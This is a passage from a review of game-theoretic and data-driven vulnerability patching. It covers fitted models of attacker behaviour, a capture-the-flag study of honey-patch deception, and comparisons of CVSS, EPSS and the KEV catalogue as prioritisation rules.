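where the sum runs over the rounds *t*ᵢ in which the outcome occurred. The number *d* sets how fast memories fade. At the standard value of 0.5, an outcome from four rounds ago contributes half as much to the sum as one from the last round. The values that best fitted the students were between 27.7 and 29.6, at which an outcome from two rounds ago contributes less than a hundred-millionth as much.

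The fitted noise was also large, from 8.4 to 13.2 compared with a standard 0.25, so the simulated players sometimes recalled older memories at random. The model describes players who react mostly to what just happened and often change their minds. For instance, an analyst who has just lost 50 points on a false alarm stops defending, even if defending worked in the previous ten rounds.

With fitted values, the model's attack and defend rates differed from the students' by 11 to 18 percentage points in a typical round, compared with 15 to 31 at the standard settings. This is a loose fit, because the rates are around 33%. On the earlier experiment, the fitted values gave errors of 13 to 54 points, depending on which group they came from. The lower errors came from the combinations that turned out best, which nobody could have picked in advance, so the model describes these players better than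 it predicts new ones.

*Security under Uncertainty* reports that people defending against computer attackers made better choices, and changed them less often, when the attacker acted at random than when it adapted. They also learned to exploit an attacker that used a minimax strategy. Such a strategy guarantees a limit on the attacker's losses, but it can still leave the defender a clear best response.

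### Planning for attackers who make mistakes

Research on security games usually describes imperfect attackers with a logit response, the rule Jiang and colleagues used for their simulated attacker. An attacker who expects to gain *u*ᵢ from target *i* chooses it with a probability proportional to e^(λ*u*ᵢ). At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. Researchers estimate λ from the choices of people playing attackers. In 2013, Thanh Nguyen and colleagues replaced the expected gain with a weighted sum of the target's coverage, the reward for success and the penalty for failure. They fitted the weights to people's choices. The weights allow for attackers who care more about one of these three factors than the expected gain implies.

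*Simulations in Cyber-Security*, a review of cognitive models, notes that most decision aids based on game theory have assumed perfectly rational attackers. It cites Yasaman Abbasi and colleagues, who predicted opponents' behaviour better by using subjective values and prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge gains, losses and probabilities.

An attacker's mistakes matter most to a defender trying to steer the attack. For example, the thief gains 4 from flaw A and 12 from flaw B, while the company loses 10 from A and 6 from B. The thief knows the company's odds of patching each flaw. With gains in thousands of euros and λ = 1, the company's average loss is as follows.

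| Probability of patching A | Loss if the thief never errs | Loss if the thief follows the logit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 1.56 | 4.25 |
| 0.35 | 2.10 | 2.84 |
| 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.70 |
| 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.04 |
| 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

When λ is 0.26, the two flaws are so close in value to the thief that a careless thief chooses almost at random, and nearly half of the attacks hit the flaw the company wanted to protect. The company should patch A about 40% of the time instead. Against the saboteur, whose gains equal the company's losses, adjusting the plan for mistakes at the same λ saves less than 1%. So teams that rely on steering attackers need this research, but teams that use the zero-sum plan can mostly ignore it.

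### A capture-the-flag study of deception

Participants in *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors* (Bhambri, Chauhan and colleagues, 2022) tried to break into programs, unlike students who only choose between "attack" and "defend". There were 18 sessions, each with one person who knew how to find and exploit flaws. Each participant received $50 and tried to steal a secret string, called the flag, from up to three vulnerable programs, always in the same order. They had copies of the programs to study.

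Each program randomly received one of three treatments: no defence, Snort or a honey-patch. Snort is a monitoring tool that filters network traffic for known attack code. A honey-patch repairs the flaw but hides the repair by sending anyone who tries the exploit to a decoy copy of the program, which contains a fake flag.

| Defence | Attempts | Real flag taken | Fake flag taken |
|---|---|---|---|
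| None | 17 | 13 | – |
| Snort | 16 | 11 | – |
| Honey-patch | 18 | 0 | 12 |

Nobody who took a fake flag realised it until the researchers told them. One participant then managed to escape from a decoy.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that deception outperforms patching, but they did not test ordinary patches. An ordinary patch that worked would also have kept every real flag safe, so the repair alone may explain the zero in the table. The experiment does show that skilled attackers can fail to notice the disguise. This is useful to a defender, because attackers who think they have succeeded reveal their methods and may stop looking for other ways in. The researchers also switched off several standard protections against memory attacks, so the 76% success rate with no defence is higher than it would be on a well-configured machine.

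The study also included a Markov game with payoffs from CVSS scores. Its solution sets how often to honey-patch each program. Bhambri and colleagues solved it first with probabilities guessed by an expert, then with probabilities based on the participants' results. With heavy weight on later rounds, the honey-patching probabilities for the three programs were 0.46, 0.08 and 0.08 using the guesses, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 using the data. The plan barely changed, but the defender's expected payoff early in the game fell, so the guesses had overstated how well the defence worked.

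The equilibrium plan did better in the early stages than choosing at random or always making the same choice, but no better than random at the end. These comparisons use the model's own payoffs, and no participant faced a defender who followed the plan.

### Patrols at airports and ports

Los Angeles airport uses a security-game program called ARMOR, air marshals use one called IRIS, and a similar program schedules US Coast Guard patrols. *Physical security to cybersecurity* argues that the same methods could help defend computers.

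The developers of these programs cannot count the attacks the programs have prevented, because terrorist attacks on any one airport are extremely rare with or without them. Instead, they compare the new schedules with uniform or hand-made ones using the game's own payoffs, check whether patrols have become harder to predict, and ask security experts or mock attackers what they think. *Simulations in Cyber-Security* attributes the programs' success to efficient randomisation. The deployments are good evidence that an agency can run a randomised plan for years and that its staff will follow it, but much weaker evidence that attacks became rarer or less damaging.

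This evidence is also hard to apply to patching because the penalties for a failed attack differ. Suppose an attack on an unguarded target is worth 10 to the attacker, who loses 90 if arrested. A coverage of 10% is then enough to make the attack unprofitable, because 10 × 0.9 = 90 × 0.1. Someone who tries an exploit on a patched machine, often from another country, usually risks very little. If there is no penalty for failure, no coverage below 100% makes the attack unprofitable. An exploit that costs 2 to build lowers the figure only to 80%. A patrol schedule that deters terrorists is therefore weak evidence that a thin, random spread of patches would deter hackers.

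Patches last, unlike patrols, and a company may have thousands of open flaws, while an airport has a few dozen targets. But attackers probe computer networks every day, so researchers could measure results there that they cannot measure at an airport.

### What the simple rules catch

A plan based on a game would have to do better than a free public ranking. Analysts describe such rankings with three numbers. Effort is the share of all flaws that a rule selects. The share caught is the proportion of the exploited flaws that the rule selects. The hit rate is the proportion of the selected flaws that attackers exploit. (Many papers call the last two coverage and efficiency, but this "coverage" is not the patching probability of the game models.)

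A common policy is to patch every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or higher. *Introducing EPSS version 4*, published by Empirical Security, a company whose staff helped to create EPSS, reports that this rule selects 50.7% of the roughly 239,000 vulnerabilities that have a CVSS score. Attackers exploit about 12,000 vulnerabilities in a month, so at most one in ten of the selected vulnerabilities would be exploited in that month, even if all 12,000 scored 7 or higher.

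Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared CVSS and EPSS at equal effort. They used one set of flaws published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 and a second from the first three months of 2026, and reconstructed the scores each flaw had 30 days after publication. They removed flaws that CISA had already put in the KEV catalogue and had each rule select the same number from the rest. Then they counted how many of the selected flaws CISA added to the catalogue in the next 180 days. CISA made 40 such additions among 38,368 flaws in the first set and 11 among 15,141 in the second.

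| Set | Effort | Caught by CVSS | Range for CVSS, depending on ties | Caught by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1% | 5 of 40 | 3–9 | 8 of 40 |
| 2025 | 5% | 5 of 40 | 3–9 | 16 of 40 |
| 2025 | 10% | 9 of 40 | 3–9 | 20 of 40 |
| Early 2026 | 1% | 1 of 11 | 1 | 2 of 11 |
| Early 2026 | 5% | 4 of 11 | 1–5 | 3 of 11 |
| Early 2026 | 10% | 5 of 11 | 1–5 | 3 of 11 |

Choosing 5% of the flaws at random would catch two of the 40 on average. EPSS did clearly better than CVSS in 2025, but the early 2026 figures are too small to show which is better.

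The range for CVSS comes from ties. In the 2025 set, 3,743 flaws were tied at the 5% cut-off with a score of 9.8, and only 1,678 of the 1,919 places were left for them. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave those places to the flaws published first. A team that ranks by CVSS alone and has time for only a few per cent of its backlog therefore chooses mostly by its software's tie-breaking rule. EPSS scores are finer, and at most 19 flaws were ever tied at the cut-off.

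The source of a CVSS score can also affect which flaws are selected. A week after publication, CVE-2025-68613 had a score of 9.9 from a provider other than the National Vulnerability Database, which put it in the top 5%. By day 30 the database had scored it 8.8, and it fell out of the CVSS selection. Its EPSS probability had meanwhile risen from 3.5% to 63.8%, and CISA listed it in March 2026. When Martinuz and Ceravolo discarded all scores from other providers, the CVSS selection included only one of the 40 flaws in the 2025 set and none of the 11 in the later one.

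The two rules chose very different flaws in 2025, with only 268 on both lists at 5% effort. A team that patched every flaw on either list would have patched 3,570 and caught 19 of the 40. Patching the top 3,837 flaws on the EPSS list would have caught 20, so combining the lists in this way was about as good as going further down the EPSS list.

The KEV catalogue is hard to beat for flaws that attackers have already used. By day 30, CISA had listed 92 flaws from the 2025 set, more than twice the 40 it added over the next 180 days. But *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts only 1,513 vulnerabilities in the catalogue, compared with 4,599 in a list from the security company VulnCheck that includes all of CISA's. By that measure, the KEV catalogue contains about a third of known exploited flaws. Some of the apparent failures in the comparison of CVSS and EPSS may therefore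 be flaws that attackers did exploit but CISA did not list.

### Why published hit rates disagree

Published results for the same rules differ enormously.

| Rule | Tested by | Hit rate | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 10 (about 2% effort) | Empirical Security | 10% | 8% |
| Empirical Security's own commercial model, 2% effort | Empirical Security | 90% | 75% |
| In the KEV catalogue | Shimizu and Hashimoto | 74.3% | 86.7% |
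| CVSS, 5% effort, 2025 set | Martinuz and Ceravolo | 0.26% | 12.5% |
| EPSS, 5% effort, 2025 set | Martinuz and Ceravolo | 0.83% | 40% |

The Empirical Security figures come from a vendor's tests of its own product. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) got its high KEV figures by comparing the catalogue with vendors' reports of exploitation. Those figures therefore measure how well two records of past attacks agree, not how well the catalogue forecasts exploitation. In the same tests EPSS had a hit rate of 4.9%, compared with 45.5% in earlier research by Jacobs and colleagues.

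Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how common exploitation is in the data. A rule that selects 5% of flaws and catches 40% of the exploited ones has a hit rate eight times the overall share of exploited flaws. If attackers exploit 5% of the flaws, as in Empirical Security's monthly count, the hit rate is 40%. If 0.1% count as exploited because CISA later listed them, as in the 2025 set, the hit rate is 0.8%. Hit rates are comparable only between rules tested on the same flaws with the same definition of exploitation.

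Martinuz and Ceravolo took all their EPSS scores from version 4. Version 5 followed on 15 June 2026, and Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* describes it as a 23% improvement.

### What past attacks cannot show

Adding an equilibrium plan to these tables could give badly wrong results, because the records reflect how people were patching at the time. For example, if the company has patched A every time, its records of the saboteur who pays 4 for each exploit will contain only attacks on B.

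The equilibrium plan, which patches A with probability 0.625, would have deterred all of the attacks by making both exploits unprofitable. It still scores poorly on the same records because it would have blocked only 37.5% of the attacks had they gone ahead. A patch that deters an attack leaves no exploited flaw to count, so it counts as wasted work under these measures.

The replays that Jiang and colleagues studied have the same fault in larger backlogs. The EPSS results above likewise show how well EPSS forecasts exploitation by attackers who are responding to today's patching habits. They don't show what would happen if everyone used EPSS to decide what to patch.

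### Field trials

None of the patching games in the earlier sections has had a published trial in a working organisation. The closest tests are the replay of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between programs, and the studies of power grids and robots. Those studies used realistic networks but simulated attackers. A company could have tried an equilibrium plan without publishing the results.

Even the more basic question of whether patching quickly prevents break-ins has had little experimental study. Maimon's *Existing Evidence for the Effectiveness of Prompt Vulnerability Patching* reviewed experimental and quasi-experimental studies from 2000 to 2016 and found none that tested it. There are good technical reasons to think that a patch works on the machine where it is installed, but it is much less certain how much an organisation gains by patching in two weeks instead of six.

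Suppose 5% of organisations suffer a break-in through an unpatched flaw each year, and a better plan cuts this by a quarter, to 3.75%. A trial would need about 4,200 organisations in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Counting attempted exploits instead of break-ins would give far more data, and honey-patches, which close a flaw but make it look open, could record the attempts.

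Attackers' choices could also be studied on a smaller scale. *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity* describes a suitable design, in which 40 paid online participants played the attacker against each of four computer defenders. One defender used a fixed strategy, one used the optimal mixture, and two updated their predictions of the individual attacker during the game. A version in which patches stay installed and payoffs come from a real backlog would test the patching models more directly than any experiment so far.

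But neither design would show how attackers react when most organisations adopt the same rule. BOD 26-04 comes closer because it changes the rule for a large group on one date, so researchers could compare which flaws attackers exploit before and after. However, they would have no similar group of agencies without the directive for comparison, and the falling cost of exploits will be changing attackers' choices at the same time.
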